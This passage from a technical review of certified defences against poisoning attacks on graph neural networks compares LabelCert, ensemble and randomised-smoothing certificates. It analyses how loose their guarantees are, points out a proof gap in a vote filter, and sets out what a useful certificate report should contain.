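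How much accuracy is lost depends on the data. On MNIST, the condition still holds for values of $C$ around 100, so it hardly restricts the choice of $C$. The condition probably also held in many of LabelCert's experiments on synthetic graphs, which used $C=0.001$ for most networks. At that value, the condition only requires each labelled node's kernel entries to add up to at most 1,000. With 20 labelled nodes and seven features of ordinary size, a GCN's entries should add up to much less. Those networks would have lost little accuracy, since cross-validation had selected this value of $C$. Sorting would have given the same sample-wise results without a solver. The collective certificate would still need a solver, because the attacker has to choose the same flips for all nodes.

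ScaLabelCert can also certify networks trained with a squared-error loss. Their predictions are linear in the labels for any amount of regularisation, the property Lingam and colleagues used in their attack. The certificate then needs no condition on $C$, but it does need the full kernel matrix for the training data. This matrix has 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the certificate without partitioning only on a smaller task, telling handwritten ones from sevens.

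On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert still certified some predictions of the SVM against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The network, however, was in effect a linear classifier, with one hidden layer and no non-linear activations, applied to features from a separately trained model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not test ScaLabelCert on graphs.

### Partition ensembles and the single-flip assumption

Another way to certify against label flips is to train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. Levine and Feizi developed this approach for images. Each flipped label belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If $n_c$ models vote for class $c$ and the winner is $c^*$, the prediction is safe against

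$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_{c^*}-\max_{c\neq c^*}\left(n_c+\mathbf 1[c<c^*]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips. The division by two reflects the fact that moving a vote from the winner to a rival closes the gap by two. The indicator $\mathbf 1[c<c^*]$ handles ties, which go to the class with the lower number.

This certificate doesn't depend on the type of model or its width, so unlike LabelCert, it applies to the networks people actually train. Its weakness is that it assumes a single flip can always turn a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and ties go to the current winner. The attacker has to turn four votes, so the standard certificate covers three flips. But the eight winning models might need 1, 2, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 flips to turn. Turning the easiest four then takes 13 flips in total, so the prediction is safe against 12.

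EnsembleCert, the method Mohgaonkar and colleagues use for this calculation, first finds how many flips it takes to switch each model to each class. It then chooses the combination of switches that changes the result with the fewest flips. This is a version of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it grows only with the square of the number of models. For wide networks, ScaLabelCert supplies the flip counts for each model. With several classes it can give only upper and lower bounds on these counts, but the resulting bounds for the whole ensemble were nearly equal.

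Their best-known result comes from CIFAR-10, with strongly regularised networks trained on a squared-error loss. Ten partitions with EnsembleCert withstood a median of 219 label flips, 26.5% more than the 173 for 1,000 partitions with the standard certificate. Because this compares two different ensembles, it doesn't separate the tightness of the certificates from the robustness of the models.

Comparing the two certificates on the same ensemble shows the looseness more clearly. With ten partitions, the standard certificate can cover at most five flips, because at most ten votes separate the winner from its rival. EnsembleCert proved a median of 219 flips for that ensemble, so the standard certificate missed nearly all of the ensemble's robustness. With 1,000 partitions, each model trained on only 50 images, and the two certificates gave the same result. A single flip could change enough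 votes, and the standard certificate was tight.

The amount of regularisation also matters. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues regularised the CIFAR-10 models only weakly, a few label flips could change the prediction of even a model trained on a large partition. EnsembleCert then gained little, and certified robustness grew almost in proportion to the number of partitions. Using few partitions was an advantage only with stronger regularisation.

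Splitting the data may not be worthwhile if a single model can be certified exactly. On the ones and sevens, a single model trained on all the data still had a certified accuracy of almost 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had fallen to zero.

EnsembleCert can also certify ensembles of finite networks, using a method that bounds the weights after each training step. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with linear networks and a few partitions. EnsembleCert certified considerably more than vote counting alone, even though the bounds for each network were loose.

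### Ensembles on sparsely labelled graphs

Partitioning works less well on graphs because they have few labels. Gosch, Chen and colleagues divided 843 training labels on Cora-ML among 80 GCNs, which left each with about ten labels for seven classes. The ensemble's clean accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GCN.

Their method, ST-GPA, gives each model extra labels that it generates itself. A hash of each node's features decides which model receives its label, so flipping the label can't move it to another model. Every model sees the whole graph but only its own share of the labels. It first spreads these labels along the edges by repeating

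$$S^{(i+1)}=\alpha\tilde A S^{(i)}+(1-\alpha)Y,$$

where $Y$ holds the known labels, $S$ holds each node's score for each class, $\tilde A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and $\alpha$ (here not a multiplier) sets how far the labels spread. The 50 highest-scoring nodes in each class receive the corresponding label. A GNN then trains on the enlarged set and adds its own most confident predictions, and a final GNN trains on the result.

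Because the models never exchange these extra labels, a flipped label still affects only one vote. Clean accuracy on Cora-ML recovered to around 80%. But the method relies on neighbours usually having the same class. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did.

ST-GPA uses the standard vote count, so an ensemble of 80 models can be certified against at most 40 label flips, or just under 5% of the labels. Nobody has reported how tight this certificate is for label flips. The transfer test that barely changed the ensemble's accuracy used poisoned edges rather than flipped labels.

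A direct test looks feasible for labels. Each of the 843 labels has six wrong alternatives, which gives 5,058 possible single flips. For each flip, only the model trained on that label needs retraining. At the reported 6.4 seconds per model, testing every flip would take about nine hours on one graphics card and would show exactly which votes a single flip can change.

Because the models train independently, the results for individual models would combine into real attacks. If the certificate covers three flips for a node and four of the winning models each switch to the closest rival after a single flip, then making those four flips together changes the prediction, so the certificate would be exactly tight for that node. If too few models switched, the certificate might be loose, and EnsembleCert's calculation could improve it.

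### Comparing the ensemble with LabelCert

Gosch, Chen and colleagues compared ST-GPA with LabelCert on the two-class version of Cora-ML. The certified accuracies, with standard deviations, were:

| Labels flipped | ST-GPA | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

They describe the results as competitive, given that LabelCert's small label sets are poorly suited to partitioning. At a 5% budget, the spread of 17.8 points is eight times the difference between the methods, so the comparison can't show which method is better. The choice of network could matter more than the method. In LabelCert's original experiments, APPNP reached 79.1% at this budget.

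At a 10% budget, ST-GPA's figure is higher than LabelCert's, 36.2% against 32.6%, but that doesn't make its certificate tighter, because the two methods certify different models. LabelCert is exact, so 32.6% is the true robust accuracy of its infinitely wide network. ST-GPA's figure is a lower bound for an ensemble of small networks. The ensemble therefore appears to be more robust at this budget, and its true robust accuracy may be higher than 36.2%.

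## What does the looseness mean for using certificates in practice?

A loose certificate misses some robust predictions, but the predictions it does certify are still guaranteed to be robust. Suppose a bank classifies 1,000 accounts with a GNN and sends every account without a certificate to a human reviewer. If 600 predictions are robust and the certificate covers 400 of them, the bank pays for 200 reviews that an exact certificate would have avoided.

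Of the other 600 predictions, 200 are robust, so the bank shouldn't treat all 600 as vulnerable. It also shouldn't assume that the 400 certified predictions are correct, because a certificate shows only that an attacker can't change the network's answer.

Looseness does the most harm to comparisons between models. The model with the higher certified accuracy may be easier to certify without being more robust, as may have happened with SGC under QPCert. A ranking is reliable if one model's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack.

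### When the attacker has already been at work

Researchers usually compute certificates around clean data, but a user may have only data that an attacker has already changed. A certificate computed around the changed data works just as well if the same threat model allows the attacker's changes to be undone. For example, suppose at most three training labels are wrong and a certificate covers up to three label flips. The certificate then covers the correct labels, so the model would have made the same prediction without the attack.

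If an attacker has already deleted two edges, a certificate against deletions doesn't cover restoring the graph, because that means adding two edges. The deletion results of Hojny, Liu, Lu and their colleagues therefore help someone who has a trusted copy of the graph and worries about later deletions. Someone who suspects that edges are already missing needs a certificate against additions, which is much harder to compute on a large graph.

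### The dispute over practical value

The case against relying on these certificates is their narrow scope. Lu and colleagues describe exact verification as limited to very small GNNs. LabelCert handles at most a few hundred labels, QPCert can take hours per node, and both certify infinitely wide networks. In *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) object that earlier provable defences allow the attacker only one type of change and often suit only one architecture or task. No mixed-integer certificate described so far covers an attacker who alters features, edges and labels together.

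Defenders of certificates reply that defences without proofs have a poor record. No future attack can overturn a valid proof, but stronger attacks soon broke most defences that had none, as Li and colleagues themselves note. Gosch and colleagues give the same reason for developing QPCert. When Mujkanovic and colleagues adaptively attacked seven defences without proofs, almost half did worse than an undefended GCN.

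This reply is convincing only where a certificate can be computed. The operator of a network with millions of accounts can't use a mixed-integer certificate, because no solver could finish computing it. For that operator, the record of broken defences is a reason to attack the model harder before deploying it, or to use a certificate that scales better.

Gosch and colleagues also defend certificates as research tools. White-box certificates such as QPCert use the internal workings of a particular model, while black-box certificates treat the model as an unknown function. They argue that white-box certificates show more directly how design choices affect worst-case behaviour. For example, results for both QPCert and LabelCert show that denser graphs can help against small poisoning budgets and hurt against large ones. A designer could attack a larger network to look for the same pattern, but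 the certificates alone can't show that the pattern carries over, since they describe infinitely wide networks on small graphs.

### Do the certified budgets matter?

A budget can be too small to interest an attacker, or so large that the allowed changes may alter a node's correct class. A few edges may be most of what identifies that class, whereas changing a few pixels rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

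*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* measured how often this happens. Nobody can tell by looking at a large graph whether a node's class has changed, so the experiments used artificial graphs with a known generating process, which made each node's most likely class calculable before and after an attack. The graphs had 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about four neighbours per node. A parameter $K$ set the distance between the class means in standard deviations. When $K$ is low, the features carry little information and the edges matter more.

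The attack connected each test node to nodes of the other class. The table gives the share of test nodes whose most likely class changed:

| Edges added | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Number of neighbours plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

For comparison, the best possible classifier that ignores edges is right for 68.4% of nodes at $K=1$, 92.6% at $K=3$ and 99.3% at $K=5$.

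By these numbers, certified accuracy can be too high. Suppose a certificate proved that 60% of predictions at $K=1$ match the node's most likely class and survive any three edge changes. At most 53.2% of nodes keep their class under all such changes, so at least 6.8% would have a certified prediction that stays the same when the right answer changes. Raising certified accuracy further for three edge changes would make the classifier worse.

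Ordinary GNNs already behave like this to some extent. At $K=0.5$, when the attack could change as many edges as a node had neighbours, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness lay beyond the point where the class changed. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known training labels along the edges, lowered this share to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy.

Real graphs are harder to judge because nobody knows how they arose. On Cora-ML, the median node with one neighbour kept its GCN prediction through more than ten edge changes. This is only tentative evidence of the same problem, because the attack was deliberately weak and the words in a paper may identify its topic regardless of what it cites.

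The results partly address the complaint about small budgets. For a node with four neighbours, one or two changed edges is a realistic test, and exact verifiers do best at such budgets. A global budget with no limit per node is harder to justify. On Cora, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 263 changes, and a sample-wise certificate has to cover the case where all of them are at a single node.

The objection doesn't apply to label poisoning, because flipping a training label doesn't change the true class of a test node. Small budgets matter there too, as the single-flip results on Citeseer showed.

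### Certificates that scale by voting

The methods that work on larger graphs certify a vote instead of a single network's output. In randomised smoothing, one network classifies many random versions of the graph, and each prediction counts as a vote. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to make such votes more accurate in *AuditVotes*. Other methods take votes from separate parts of the graph, as in ST-GPA, an ensemble by Gosch, Chen and colleagues. PGNNCert, by Li and colleagues, is another such ensemble against poisoning.

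| Method | Attack | Guarantee | Reported cost | Evidence on looseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Lai and colleagues) | Edges, test time | 99.9% confidence per node | 10,000 random graphs, about 9 minutes for Cora-ML | Attacks on 30 chosen nodes, with different noise settings |
| Edge splitting, AGNNCert (Lai and colleagues) | Edges, test time | Certain | About an hour for 2.4 million nodes | No attack reported |
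| PGNNCert (Li and colleagues) | Edges and nodes, poisoning | Certain | 50 or 60 training runs | One standard attack, at other budgets |
| ST-GPA (Gosch, Chen and colleagues) | Edges, poisoning | Certain | Typically 800 rounds of training | One transferred attack |

None of these experiments establishes how tight the certificate is. The methods scale because they use very little information about the network's internals, which also makes them loose.

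### How randomised smoothing loses precision

SparseSmooth, the smoothing method that Lai and colleagues build on, adds each missing edge with probability $p_+$ and deletes each existing one with probability $p_-$. The network classifies 10,000 graphs randomized this way, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction.

Their main test against added edges uses $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.6$. With these values, an edge that is missing from the clean graph appears in 20% of the random graphs, or in 40% if the attacker adds it. Adding the edge therefore makes random graphs that contain it twice as likely and those without it 0.75 times as likely.

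Now suppose there are two classes and the vote is 70% to 30%. The certificate doesn't account for how the network treats the edge, so it uses the worst case, in which every graph with the edge votes for the runner-up. The 20 points from those graphs double to 40, and the runner-up's other 10 points shrink to 7.5. The winner still has 52.5%, so the prediction is certified against this one addition. A vote of 60% to 40% would become 45% to 55% in the worst case, and the certificate would fail. The real network might hardly react to the edge, but drawing more random graphs wouldn't remove the worst-case assumption.

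The limit for one added edge is therefore a two-thirds majority. Because the vote shares come from a sample, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Among 2,000 certified nodes, up to two certificates could be false on average.

The noise needed for large budgets can ruin the network's accuracy. On Cora-ML, this noise adds nearly 800,000 random edges and leaves only about 3,200 of the 7,981 real ones. SparseSmooth's accuracy is 14.0% without an attack, and its certified accuracy is still 14.0% when the attacker adds 20 edges. A model that puts every node in the same class would produce a similarly flat result on a seven-class graph.

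Lai and colleagues repair each random graph before passing it to the network. They score every pair of nodes by how similar their features are, then remove edges between dissimilar nodes and add edges between similar ones. Their best version raises certified accuracy at 20 added edges to 71.2%. The relative gain of about 400% is so large mainly because the starting accuracy was very low.

The repair step also makes the input graph's edges matter less. Whatever those edges are, it always connects the most similar pairs of nodes and never connects the least similar ones, so an attacker can influence only the pairs in between. On Citeseer, the certified accuracy is 70.9% with either 0 or 20 added edges. On T-Finance, a network of financial transactions, it is 86.8% at every budget from 0 to 30.

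An MLP would also have a flat curve, and Lai and colleagues give no MLP baseline for certified accuracy. The MLPs of Gosch, Chen and colleagues classify 74.0% of nodes correctly on Cora-ML and 70.4% on CiteSeer. Those MLPs had more than twice as many training labels, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows why the baseline is needed. The T-Finance result is only an overall accuracy, whereas a bank would want to know how many of the illicit accounts the certificate covers.

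### A filter that breaks the proof

Lai and colleagues also test a filter that discards votes in which the network has low confidence. They present a proof that any filter preserves the certificate, but they overlook that an attack can change how many votes the filter discards.

The numbers above give a counterexample. Suppose random graphs without the extra edge produce votes for class A, and graphs with it produce votes for class B. The filter keeps all the votes for B but, based on other random edges, only 60% of the votes for A. Of every 100 votes on the clean graph, 48 for A and 20 for B remain. A has 71% of the remaining votes, more than the required two thirds, so the method certifies the prediction against one added edge. When the attacker adds that edge, 36 votes for A and 40 for B remain, so the prediction changes to B.

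Results obtained with the filter therefore don't count as proved. The accuracies quoted above come from runs without it, so the standard proof applies to them.

### Structure poisoning and the MLP baseline

In PGNNCert, a hash function assigns every edge of the training graph to one of 50 or 60 subgraphs, and one GNN trains on each. A poisoned edge can change only one GNN's vote. A second version keeps all the edges leaving a node in the same subgraph, so an attacker who inserts a node can change only one vote, however many edges the node has. But changing an edge between existing nodes can now affect two votes, one for each direction.

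On Cora-ML with 60 subgraphs, this second version has a certified accuracy of 58.8% against 25 changes. Under Metattack, a standard poisoning attack, accuracy is 67.5% after 20 changes and 66.8% after 30, so the gap at 25 changes is probably eight or nine points. But accuracy without an attack is also 67.5%, so Metattack barely lowered it, and a stronger attack might close much of the gap.

The MLP baseline is harder to beat. Gosch, Chen and colleagues ran the second version of PGNNCert with 60 subgraphs on its original data splits, and its certified accuracy was below the MLP's accuracy on every dataset they tried. Because the MLP ignores edges, it gave a better guarantee on those datasets against attacks that only poison edges.

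Looseness may not be the main reason the ensemble does worse than an MLP. When Cora-ML's edges are split among 60 subgraphs, each subgraph has about 133 edges for 2,810 nodes, so most nodes have no neighbours. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that a plain GCN ensemble on the same graph was less accurate than the MLP, even without an attack, once there were more than about 30 parts. Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack, so even an exact certificate couldn't have raised that ensemble's certified accuracy above the MLP's accuracy.

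They also dispute Li and colleagues' claim that PGNNCert's threat model covers changes to node features. In node classification, every subgraph contains every node. If an attacker changes the features of a labelled node, all the networks train on the altered features, so all the votes can change.

ST-GPA adds new edges to make up for the missing ones. It typically splits the graph into 800 parts, which leaves about ten edges per part on Cora-ML. For each part, it trains a GNN and connects the pairs of nodes that this GNN most confidently places in the same class. It then trains a second GNN on the enlarged graph, whose prediction counts as one vote. As with the extra labels, a poisoned edge still affects only one vote.

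With these extra edges, certified accuracy exceeded the MLP baseline over part of the budget range, on graphs including Cora-ML and PubMed. The guarantee can reach at most 400 edge changes, or 5% of the edges in Cora-ML. How much a GNN can gain over the MLP depends on how useful the edges are in the first place. These are the accuracies that Gosch, Chen and colleagues report for single networks without an attack:

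| Graph | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% |
| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% |

On Cora-ML, a certificate for an ensemble as accurate as this GCN would, at best, beat the MLP by fewer than five points. On CiteSeer, the GCN is less accurate than the MLP even without an attack.

Like the label version, this one helps only if at least about 60% of edges join nodes of the same class. In Cora, 81% do. Large graphs are also a problem, because the created edges can outnumber the original ones. On ogbn-arxiv, each part took about 68 seconds even when the method created only as many edges as the original graph had, so 800 parts would take about 15 hours on one graphics card.

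### What a useful report of a certificate states

A useful report gives the outcome for every test node, with the same model and the same budget for the certificate and the attack. For 1,000 nodes, it might contain these counts:

| Outcome | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 180 |
| Correct, but changed by an attack | 210 |
| Correct and certified | 430 |
| Undecided when the time ran out | 60 |
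| Undecided after the solver finished | 120 |

Certified accuracy is 43% and accuracy under attack is 61%. More solving time could close at most 6 of the 18 percentage points between them. Closing the other 12 would require a tighter program or a stronger attack. With an exact program, the last row would be zero.

Researchers should report the time limit with these counts, since 60 timeouts after five minutes mean something different from 60 after two hours. They should also report any cases they dropped because of solver errors and any classes they didn't check, because the number of undecided nodes doesn't include this information.

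The report should also name the attack and say whether it was adaptive or transferred, and whether it targeted each node separately or all of them together. The attack and the certificate have to use the same budget. Li and colleagues give a certified accuracy for 25 changes but attack with 20, 30 and 40, so readers have to guess the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

The baseline is an MLP trained on the same labels. In the example, the comparison is undecided if the MLP's accuracy under the same threat model lies between 43% and 61%. If the attacker can also lower the MLP's accuracy, the MLP needs its own pair of bounds.

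Finally, the report should specify which model the proof covers, how that model was trained and, for smoothing, the confidence level. A proof about an infinitely wide network, or about the majority vote of 800 networks, doesn't apply to the single network that an operator runs.
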